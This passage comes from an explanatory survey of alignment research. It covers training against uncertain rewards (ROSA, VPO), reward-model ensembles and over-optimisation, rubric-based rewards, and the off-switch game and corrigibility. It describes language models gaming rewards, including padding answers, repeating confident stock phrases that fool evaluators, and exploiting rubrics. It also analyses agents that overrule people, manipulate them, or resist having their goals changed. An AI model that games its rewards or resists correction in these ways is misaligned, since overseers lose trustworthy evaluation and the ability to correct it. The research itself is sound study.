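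The sum covers the k candidates with the most weight, where k is the largest number that keeps all their probabilities above zero. With two or more draws, all candidates get the same probability if their weights are equal, but the least likely may get zero if the weights are unequal. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the policy never takes the third candidate's action if there are two or three draws, and takes it 11 per cent of the time if there are four. Ignoring the least likely candidates is a weakness if, as Armstrong expects, the true reward is complicated and so has a low weight.

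More draws help such a candidate, but they can slow learning. When there are far more draws than candidates, almost every set satisfies all the candidates even before the policy reaches the best proportions, so no action earns much credit. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest using fewer than twice as many draws as candidates. They also tested a smoother version, ROSA+Softmax, which replaces the highest score with an average weighted towards high scores.

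In the two-candidate example, ROSA works like a concave combining rule, because the policy's expected score on candidate 1 is p and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ flattens as p rises. Applying such a curve to an estimated score introduces bias. ROSA avoids this because it scores actual sets of actions, and the average of those scores is exactly the objective. Applying a concave rule to each action separately would not encourage the policy to vary its choice, because every useful action scores 1 on one candidate and 0 on the other, so none is more balanced than another.

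### Opposed rewards, answer lengths and unreliable judges

In the first language experiment, a very small model was given three integers and produced five more. One reward was 1 if all five had the same parity as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if all five had the opposite parity, and 0 for a mixture. The other reward was the negative of the first. With ordinary training on the average of the two rewards, the model learned nothing, because that average is 0 for every output. After ROSA training, about half of the model's outputs satisfied each reward.

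After training, someone who knows which kind of output they want needs only a few attempts to get it. But each of these outputs scores 1 on one reward and −1 on the other, so without someone to choose among them, the model does no better on average than it did before.

In the second experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with four equally weighted candidate rewards. All four required a correct answer, but each gave 1 only for answers within its own range of lengths: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. Ordinary training produced answers mostly in the second range. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and was no less accurate overall.

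Long answers were meant to teach more. One ROSA-trained model used 4,245 characters to evaluate (1 + 2i)6 − 3i in one answer and 196 in another. The longer answer repeats the same two lines of algebra several times, between general remarks about why complex numbers are useful. It meets the length requirement mostly with padding. ROSA divides a policy's effort among the candidate rewards but does nothing to stop the policy from exploiting each one.

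The experiment closest to a test of the defence used eight judges to score the model's answers to each mathematics problem. Each judge had a target answer and gave 1 to any response that matched it. Six, three or one of the eight targets were correct, depending on the setting, and the model was not told which. ROSA was more robust to the bad judges than ordinary training on the average of the eight scores. It also beat two pessimistic ensembles, one using the lowest score and the other using the mean minus the standard deviation. On unseen problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition, ROSA training gave higher pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct.

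The pessimistic rules were unlikely to do well in this test. Every setting included some wrong judges, so no response could satisfy all eight, and the lowest score was always 0. The other rule subtracts the standard deviation from the mean. An answer that matches three of the eight judges has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484, so it gets about −0.11, less than the 0 given to an answer that matches no judge. When three judges are correct and all reward the same answer, this rule therefore discourages the correct answer. The comparison with ordinary training is more informative.

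ROSA's success here may also depend on what kind of mistakes the judges make. If a wrong target is unrelated to the problem, a model can't learn to predict it for new problems, and correct mathematics is the only pattern left to learn. If several judges shared a misconception, the model could learn that too, and a share of ROSA's answers would follow it. The programmers and reward writers described earlier often made the same mistakes, so the judges on a real panel might well share misconceptions.

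### Several answers in one reply

ROSA's draws are independent, so two of them may be the same. VPO, a method from Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, has the model write three answers in a single reply, so that it can make each one different from those before it. The training program then draws many random sets of weights for the rewards, finds the best answer under each set, and gives the whole reply the average of those best scores. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this is ROSA's objective with a random weighted sum as the candidate reward. They also note drawbacks of using a single reply, including long outputs and the lack of separate credit for each answer.

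VPO uses different weightings to keep the model trying different approaches. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues assume that the right weights are known, so they did not design it to handle uncertainty about the reward. The table shows the average score under the known weights, first for the best of 3 answers and then for the best of 30. The fixed-reward column shows a method that also trains for the best of several independent answers but does not vary the weights.

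| Task | Untrained | Ordinary training | Best of several, fixed reward | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several paragraphs | 0.310, then 0.423 | 0.711, then 0.728 | 0.757, then 0.802 | 0.742, then 0.832 |
| Mazes | 0.341, then 0.714 | 0.432, then 0.432 | 0.526, then 0.577 | 0.512, then 0.593 |
| Chains of five linked clues | 0.081, then 0.153 | 0.212, then 0.236 | 0.206, then 0.237 | 0.213, then 0.279 |
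| Calling software tools | 0.112, then 0.123 | 0.921, then 0.925 | 0.940, then 0.954 | 0.897, then 0.952 |

With 30 answers, VPO beat ordinary training on every task. On three of the four, however, rewarding the best of several answers under a fixed reward produced most or all of the same gain. On the linked clues, a model that wrote several answers in one reply under a fixed reward scored 0.267, close to VPO's 0.279. Varying the weights therefore seems to add a modest amount to the gain from training on sets of answers. Varying them while scoring one answer at a time did not help in the mazes, where the best of 30 again scored 0.432. Linearity predicts this result, because the random weightings averaged to the fixed weighting.

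In the mazes, the untrained model did better with 30 attempts than any of the trained ones. Training improved the model's typical answer but removed some of its best ones, and VPO only partly prevented this loss.

On competitive programming problems, ordinary training gave better results with one attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. VPO had no advantage when five measures of answer quality nearly agreed. It would probably help just as little if the candidate rewards were all small variations on one reward.

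With enough answers allowed, the best set under VPO's objective contains a best answer for every possible weighting of the candidates. Such a set would be useful if the true reward were an unknown weighted average of the candidates and someone could recognise the right answer. But the set never needs an answer that isn't best under any weighting, so it can leave out a compromise like plan Y in the case where it scored 2.5 on every candidate.

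### Who chooses among the draws?

ROSA rewards a set of actions that includes a good one for each candidate, rather than behaviour that is acceptable under every candidate. Any one of those actions may be terrible under the other candidates. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the policy for two draws takes the first action 80 per cent of the time. If nobody selects among its actions, each earns an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, compared with 0.8 for always taking the first action. The policy for four draws earns only about 0.57.

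GX-Chen and colleagues say that ROSA produces diversity without sacrificing expected reward. This is true when the actions it varies between have the same average score, as when equally weighted candidates each favour a different action. It is not true in this example.

The value of the method therefore depends on who or what selects the answer. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the answers is correct, which assumes a perfect judge. In a student project at Stanford University, Bejar trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles with some of the rewards wrong. The errors reduced the accuracy of the model's single answers much more than its chance of including a correct answer in a large set. So a model trained on faulty rewards may still produce correct answers, but they have to be picked out, and automatic checkers often fail to identify a language model's correct answers.

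The earlier three-plan example shows the effect of a poor selector. Plan X scored −10, 12 and 12 on the three candidates, N scored 10, −3 and −3, and Y scored 4 on each. With equal weights and two draws, the best ROSA policy takes X with probability 0.53, N with probability 0.30 and Y with probability 0.17. A selector who knows the right candidate gets an average score of 7.4, well above Y's 4. A selector who goes by the average of the candidates picks X whenever it is available, 78 per cent of the time, which brings back the behaviour the designer wanted to avoid. With no selector, the average score is 3.6.

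Selection works best on proposals that someone can inspect before they are used, such as draft answers, computer code or designs for new drugs. It does not help if the agent has already acted on each draw. Suppose such an agent makes ten decisions, again with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and a single action that serves the wrong candidate does permanent harm. If the agent always takes the first action, the chance of harm is 20 per cent. If it chooses at random each time, taking the first action with probability 0.8, the chance is about 91 per cent, because it will probably take the wrong action at least once whichever candidate is right.

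A compromise action that does no permanent harm under either candidate would reduce that chance to zero, even if it were not the best action under either. In the three-plan example, an agent that always takes Y scores 4 whichever candidate is right. The ROSA policy gives a skilled selector a higher score on average, but if candidate 1 is right, both of its draws will be X about 28 per cent of the time, and even a perfect selector must then accept −10 or reject both.

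## Do ensembles of reward models stop language models from gaming the reward?

Developers of language models usually train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward. A language model trained with a single reward model learns to exploit that reward model's mistakes. Using an ensemble of reward models reduces this exploitation when the reward models make different mistakes, but gives little protection against mistakes they all share.

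### How optimising a reward model goes wrong

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard method:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A network learns to give each answer a score r, so that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). A lead of 1 point means a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 3 points means 95 per cent.
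3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty, which is λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the model's answers have drifted. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become.

To study what happens under heavy optimisation, researchers often use a large reward model in place of people. The large model labels the comparisons, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the language model trains on the smaller one. In the experiments for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the smaller model's score kept rising while the larger model's score rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward roughly follows

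R(d) = d × (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train on the comparisons directly, so leaving out the separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

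*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows why a weak penalty amplifies errors in the reward model. The best policy for the penalised objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. If the reward model overrates one answer by 1 point, the odds of that answer against a correctly scored one rise by an extra factor of e^(1/λ), which is 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

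### Three ways to combine the scores

With an ensemble, several reward models score each answer and a rule combines their scores. Three rules are common:

- The mean rule averages the scores.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score, which is maximin applied to one answer at a time.
- The uncertainty-weighted rule takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance, so it penalises answers on which the members disagree.

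Suppose five reward models score three answers, and the uncertainty-weighted rule subtracts half the variance.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor, overrated by one member | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Poor, overrated by every member | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean puts the second answer above the good one, and the two cautious rules don't. All three rules put the third answer first.

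Under any of these rules, training still maximises a single reward function, so an ensemble helps only if the combined function's errors are smaller or harder to exploit than those of the individual models.

### The first experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models for a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. All five learned from the same comparisons on 46,000 prompts and differed only in their random seed, which set the initial values of the final layer and the order of the data. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and measured the true reward. In some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

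The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the ensemble picks the one with the highest combined score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final true reward over single reward models by up to about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and up to about 75 per cent when they were noisy. The true reward never declined under the two cautious rules, but it declined under the mean when the labels were noisy.

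Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

All five members of these ensembles started from the same pretrained network, which was a weakness. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this mattered. They pretrained five networks with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully, and writing summaries that agree with their source.

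They also had to give the reward models a common zero, because comparisons don't determine it and the worst-case rule, like maximin, depends on it. They did this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when picking the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time on the first two tasks. Ensembles of five did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

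However, some errors appeared in every reward model in the ensemble, and optimisation exaggerated them. Summaries became too short when Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy and too long when they trained for general quality. Assistants overused stock formats. In one case, every member gave a positive score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

### One large reward model or several small ones?

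An ensemble takes more compute to train and run than any one of its members, so a fairer comparison keeps the total size fixed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared one reward model with an uncertainty-weighted ensemble of three smaller ones of the same total size, while testing a method of their own. The table shows the percentage of the language model's answers that a stronger model scored above a reference answer.

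| Task and language model | Before training | One reward model | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

When the task was following instructions, training on one reward model made the language model worse, while training on the ensemble kept it at about its starting level. For summarization, where a single reward model was useful for training, the ensemble did worse than the single model every time. The ensemble's smaller members are presumably less accurate, and agreement among them doesn't make up for that. With Pythia 1B, though, larger members didn't help either. Four of the six ensemble results come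 from a single run, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

Another option is to create the variety inside one reward model. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied parts of a network several times, trained the copies to specialise and then averaged their weights into a model of ordinary size. In a test with a language model of 1.1 billion parameters, this merged reward model generally led to higher true reward than ensembles of four seeds under any of the three rules, although the true reward still fell somewhat after its peak.

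### How fast the average improves

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking under certain conditions. Their argument has three steps:

1. Compare a policy trained on the true reward with one trained on a proxy. The second loses at most C × s × ε of true reward. Here ε is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two rewards on the starting model's answers, s is the standard deviation of the true reward on those answers, and C depends on the penalty λ.
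2. If the members' errors are independent and average to zero, they partly cancel. The ε of an average of n members then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
3. The limit on the loss therefore shrinks at the same rate, so four times as many members halve it.

The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and, more importantly, that the reward models are unbiased, meaning that for every answer, the average score over all the reward models the training procedure might produce equals the true reward. This is a form of realizability, since it places the true reward at the centre of the family. If the procedure always produces reward models that overrate long answers by 2 points, averaging a million of them does not remove the error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic errors of this kind to future work.

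The errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found in every member are systematic in this sense. Mislabelled comparisons also cause systematic errors when all the members learn from them, because retraining with a new seed doesn't change the labels.

### How correlation limits an ensemble

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when errors are correlated. Suppose that every member's error has variance σ² and that any two errors have correlation ρ. Each error is then the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n members leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by n:

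variance of the mean error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Suppose each member has variance σ² = 1 and each pair has correlation ρ = 0.5. The average of four members then has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, and the average of sixteen has 0.531. Adding more members cannot bring the variance below 0.5. If the members were independent, averaging four would reduce it to 0.25.

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of members, which is how many independent ones would do equally well.

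| Correlation of errors | 4 members | 16 members | 100 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Choosing the answer with the highest score also tends to select for large errors. If an ensemble chooses among K answers by its members' average score, and the error in that average has variance v, the chosen answer's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, provided that very large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve. The limit is therefore the same for one member choosing among 16 answers, four members whose errors have correlation 0.5 choosing among 84, and four members with independent errors choosing among 65,536.

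How much an ensemble's members disagree depends only on their individual errors, which averaging already reduces, so disagreement is an unreliable way to judge the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. For example, every member could give an answer a score of 8 because its true quality is 8, or because its true quality is 5 and they share an error of 3. The uncertainty-weighted rule cannot detect shared errors either.

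Afrin and Shihab audited real reward models and found that panels of four had an effective size of about 1.5 independent models. If the members' errors have equal variance, this implies a correlation of about 0.56 between them, so adding more members of the same kind could not raise the effective size above 1.8. The true effective size may be somewhat larger, because the audit measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge's scores looks like an error that all the members share.

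They also had five judges choose among 32 answers that a very small language model wrote to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one of the 32 was correct for about 37 per cent of the problems, but choosing by the judges' average score found a correct answer for only 10 per cent. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reached 10.8 per cent, which is too close to the average's result to tell them apart. Using all five judges raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over using one judge at a time.

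### An ensemble that endorsed wrong answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model without giving it any correct answers. An evaluator, also a language model, reads each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gives to "Yes". When the model evaluated its own solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, almost as fast as with rewards based on the correct answers.

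With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer many times and to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy on GSM8K still collapsed late in training. The model had learned new stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

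This is strong evidence against relying on a mixed panel, because averaging logarithms is already cautious. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given 0.31. A single very low probability would therefore have greatly reduced the model's reward. In the ROSA experiment with eight judges, the incorrect judges' errors may have been unrelated, whereas these evaluators seem to have shared a bias towards accepting confident statements.

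### Rewards made of many written criteria

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers increasingly use rubrics, which list criteria for the answer to one prompt, such as mentioning a drug's main side effects. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The reward therefore covers many objectives but depends on a single judge.

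Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Three frontier models then checked the criteria for which the trained model had newly gained credit. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

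A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. The frontier models preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they compared medical answers using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they compared answers without them. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

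Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9 per cent went to checking correctness or penalising unwanted content. The rubrics had many criteria, but most of them failed to check for the same problems. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it might mislead.

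Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to game by ignoring a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step. A stronger judge, not used in training, scored the results. With full rubrics, an 8-billion-parameter model reached its best score on science questions after about 200 steps and had lost 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it lost 16.4 points, and its average score over the last 200 steps was 57.4, compared with 50.4 for full rubrics. On medical questions the gain was 2 points.

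The random selections average out to the full rubric, so the benefit must come from the noise. Suppose two answers are each 10 points better than average, one because of a single 10-point criterion and the other because of ten 1-point criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, the first answer's lead has a standard deviation of 5 points and the second's only 1.6. The noise should make the model slower to learn tricks that satisfy a single criterion, though Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

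Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a group worked better in both subjects and at every model size tested. Putting more weight on the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones did worse on medical questions than leaving the rubric unchanged.

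Other researchers are working on the causes of gaming. The test system in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a judge known biases so that researchers can study how they lead to gaming, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. In experiments so far, better judges have reduced gaming a lot and dropout has reduced it a little, but neither has ended it.

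### When another member adds information

In the earlier example, the four members' errors have correlation 0.5 and their average has a variance of 0.625. Adding a fifth member of the same kind lowers the variance to 0.6. Adding one that is no more accurate, but whose errors are independent of the others', lowers it to 0.8² × 0.625 + 0.2² × 1 = 0.44, which is lower than any number of extra members of the first kind could bring it.

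A new random seed in fine-tuning adds some independence, and a new seed in pretraining adds more. Using models from different developers should add still more, but the evaluators in the GSM8K experiment came from different developers and still accepted the same false assurances. They had probably learned from similar text, and people who write reward functions separately also tend to make mistakes in the same places. The audit by Afrin and Shihab doesn't show how much a different developer adds, because the models in each of its two-member panels came from the same family.

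Evidence that doesn't come from a model's judgement can add much more. When Rentschler and Roberts showed a single evaluator the correct answer on 10 per cent of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable through the long training run. Showing it on 1 per cent also prevented the collapse, though accuracy fell slightly. Reassuring phrases add little to a wrong answer's score when the evaluator has the correct one, so the model no longer gained from using them everywhere. The single evaluator did better than the panel of four.

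School mathematics has correct answers to check against, but most medical advice does not, so a designer may have to pay experts to judge a small sample. Answers of known quality are also the only way to find out which reward models are worth adding, because a model whose scores differ from the others' may add independent information or may just be noisy.

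## Does the protection last as the agent learns more and becomes more capable?

An agent that is unsure which candidate reward function is right has a reason to ask people and to let them stop it. That reason weakens as the agent becomes confident, even if it has settled on the wrong one. Greater capability causes a separate problem, because an agent that can bring about more outcomes needs a reward function that is right about more of them.

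### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person can't write down exactly what they want, so the robot has only a probability distribution for U. It has three choices:

- act at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

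A person who judges correctly allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, which is never less than the value of the other two choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

For example, let U be 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 on average and waiting for the person to decide is worth 8, so the robot gains 4 by waiting. If the robot becomes 99 per cent confident that U is 10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so the gain falls to 0.2. If it becomes certain, the gain is zero.

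When the robot gains little by waiting for a person's decision, even a small chance that the person is wrong can outweigh the gain. If the person chooses wrongly with some fixed probability, the 80 per cent confident robot waits only if that probability is below one in three, and the 99 per cent confident robot only if it is below about one in fifty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model, in which people err less often when more is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's errors. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

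It is sensible for the car to ignore the toddler because its confidence is justified. But the calculation is the same when the confidence is misplaced. A robot that is 99 per cent sure a harmful action is beneficial would overrule a person who is right 19 times out of 20.

The robot must also treat the person's decision as evidence about U. If it models the decision as a random event, waiting is never worth more than the better of acting and switching off. This matters for the scoring reading of the proposal, in which a fixed panel of candidates scores the agent's behaviour. Being switched off is then just another outcome, and the agent has no reason to allow it unless the panel scores it well.

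### What the chance to learn changes

Rohin Shah wrote in a comment on *When Goodharting is optimal* that an agent that can gather information about the true reward almost always does worse if it treats the average of the candidates, or the most likely one, as a fixed reward to maximise. Armstrong agreed.

The left-right robot shows how large the difference can be. It gave the left-hand candidate a probability of 50.1 per cent, went left and stayed there, with an expected score of 501 over 1,000 turns. If it could find out which candidate was right, it would do better to ask first, provided the answer took fewer than 499 turns. At 99 per cent confidence, asking would be better only if the answer took fewer than 10 turns, and at 99.95 per cent even a one-turn delay would be too long. In the model by Turner and colleagues, the prospect of an answer also gave an agent reason to keep its options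 open.

Both results depend on which reward functions are among the candidates. If the true reward is missing and every candidate assigns a plan positive value, the robot is certain that U is positive. It then gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error makes it prefer to act.

### Correcting the way an agent learns

An agent learns about its reward by a rule that turns observations of people into beliefs about what they want, and that rule may be wrong. For example, a household robot might infer its owner's wishes mainly from purchases while the owner is trying to give up cigarettes. Each packet the owner buys multiplies the odds that they want cigarettes by 1.1, and a plain request to stop buying them divides the odds by 1,000. If the odds start even, they are still about 190,000 to 1 in favour of cigarettes after 200 packets and one request. The robot therefore keeps buying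 cigarettes, even though it has taken the request into account as its rule requires.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* (corrigibility means accepting correction) describes this failure in general terms. An agent could make every update that its current formula for moral uncertainty implies, and then ignore its programmers. Designers want an agent that allows for the formula itself being wrong, without treating that possibility as just another uncertainty within the formula, but nobody has defined this attitude precisely.

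This problem is known as fully updated deference, because the agent defers to people only until it has learned everything it expects to learn from them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a disagreement about it between two research groups. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, founded by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, hopes to build systems that learn what people want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that anyone knows how to do this at all, let alone correctly. In a typical success so far, a program set a few free parameters in a model of helicopter flight by watching a skilled pilot, but a model of human values would presumably need far more parameters.

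Adding more models of how people behave may not help either. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Armstrong's post about the robot and the vases, pointed out that the most accurate model of a person might be a microscopic physical one with no goals in it. An agent that selected models only for accuracy would then have no human goals to serve.

Another commenter there, Wei Dai, referred Armstrong to an analysis by Jessica Taylor of several ways in which an agent might model a person's values:

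- The person knows exactly what they want, and knows that the agent is listening. The agent expects them to communicate all of it, perhaps as a computer program, which no real person could write.
- The person knows what they want but is unaware of the agent. The agent learns by watching, and has a reason to manipulate the person into revealing more, for instance by staging moral dilemmas.
- The person is unsure what they want and can never find out. The agent maximises something like a weighted average of the possibilities, just as if there were no uncertainty.
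- The person gradually discovers what they want. The agent keeps them alive as a source of moral observations, and again may manipulate them to get better ones.

In several of these cases, the agent might learn faster by analysing the person's brain, perhaps by physically taking it apart. It could then predict what the person would have said without observing them further, so its learning rule would have to be right from the start. Taylor concluded that uncertainty about what people want does not by itself make an agent accept correction.

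An agent could instead learn people's preferences about its own behaviour. It should not be hard to learn that people would rather an agent listen when they correct it than dissect them to predict the corrections. But accepting correction then becomes a separate aim, whereas in the off-switch game it followed from the agent's uncertainty.

### Uncertainty that never ends

If deference fades because uncertainty fades, a designer might try to make the uncertainty permanent. Armstrong told Dai that the uncertainty in Armstrong's proposal would never go away completely. Dai had two objections. First, the agent would use a huge share of its resources on values that people might have had but don't. Second, it would have a reason to obstruct people working out their own values, because once they had done so they would want to shut it down or change its goals. Avoiding this would require a separate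 way to keep the agent correctable, and Dai thought that this would then provide most of the safety.

Armstrong replied that designers could accept a known loss to avoid a likely disaster, especially if what people value has diminishing returns. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. An agent that balances ten candidates, as in the earlier example, spends a tenth of its resources on the right one. If value grows in proportion to resources, balancing is better than pursuing a single best guess only if the guess has more than a 90 per cent chance of being worthless. If value grows with the logarithm of resources and there are 10²⁰ units, a tenth of them yields 19/20 of the possible value, so balancing is better if that chance is above 5 per cent.

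That answers Dai's first objection but makes the second one worse. Suppose an agent gives two candidates equal weight and scores each by the base-10 logarithm of the resources spent on it. An equal split of 10²⁰ units scores about 19.7. If people decided that the first candidate was right and rebuilt the agent to spend all but one unit on it, leaving one for the second, the outcome would score 10 by the agent's current standard, so the agent has a strong reason to prevent the change. An agent with linear scores and equal weights would lose nothing, because it values every split equally. Armstrong did not claim to have solved this, and described the proposal as closer to a design for low-impact agents than for correctable ones.

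Armstrong also said that "uncertainty" was not quite the right word, and called the problem fuzziness instead. An image classifier draws a boundary between cats and dogs that nobody gave it, and an agent would have to draw a similar boundary between acceptable and unacceptable worlds. Some cases near the boundary would stay unclear even to someone who knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains, and Armstrong doubted that any Bayesian framework describes them well. If so, the off-switch argument does not apply to these cases. In that argument, an agent gains by waiting for a person's decision because the decision reveals something about U, but here there is no fact to reveal, so waiting is worth no more than acting.

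### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer must tell a very capable agent about the true reward for the result to be safe. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The reward depends only on the outcome, and not on how the agent brought it about.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
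- The agent then learns everything about the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- The true reward of each outcome is independent of the true reward of every other outcome, and of which outcomes the agent can bring about.

One definition of catastrophe sets a safety threshold between the performance of two robots and counts anything below it as catastrophic. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, so its performance is above the threshold. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function uses all its power to rearrange the world into something nobody wanted, so its performance is below the threshold. Similarly, a coding agent that acted at random would be unlikely to do much damage to an energy grid, because even getting a code change accepted takes skill.

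The theorem says that a proxy can reach the threshold t only if the information it carries about the true reward, in bits, is at least

[t × log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))] / p.

The baseline b is the average true reward of an outcome chosen without regard to what the designer wants, counting negative rewards as 0. The attainability p is an upper limit on the chance, judged before anyone knows the environment, that the agent will be able to bring about any given outcome.

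With t = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p = 0.001, the part in square brackets is 2.33, so the proxy needs about 2,300 bits. The agent in effect works down the proxy's ranking of outcomes until it finds one that it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being achievable, the agent will typically pass about a thousand first, so all of the outcomes near the top of the ranking have to be good. Raising the average value of one outcome from 0.01 to 0.5 takes at least 2.33 bits, and the designer has to do this for about a thousand outcomes because they don't know which one the agent will reach.

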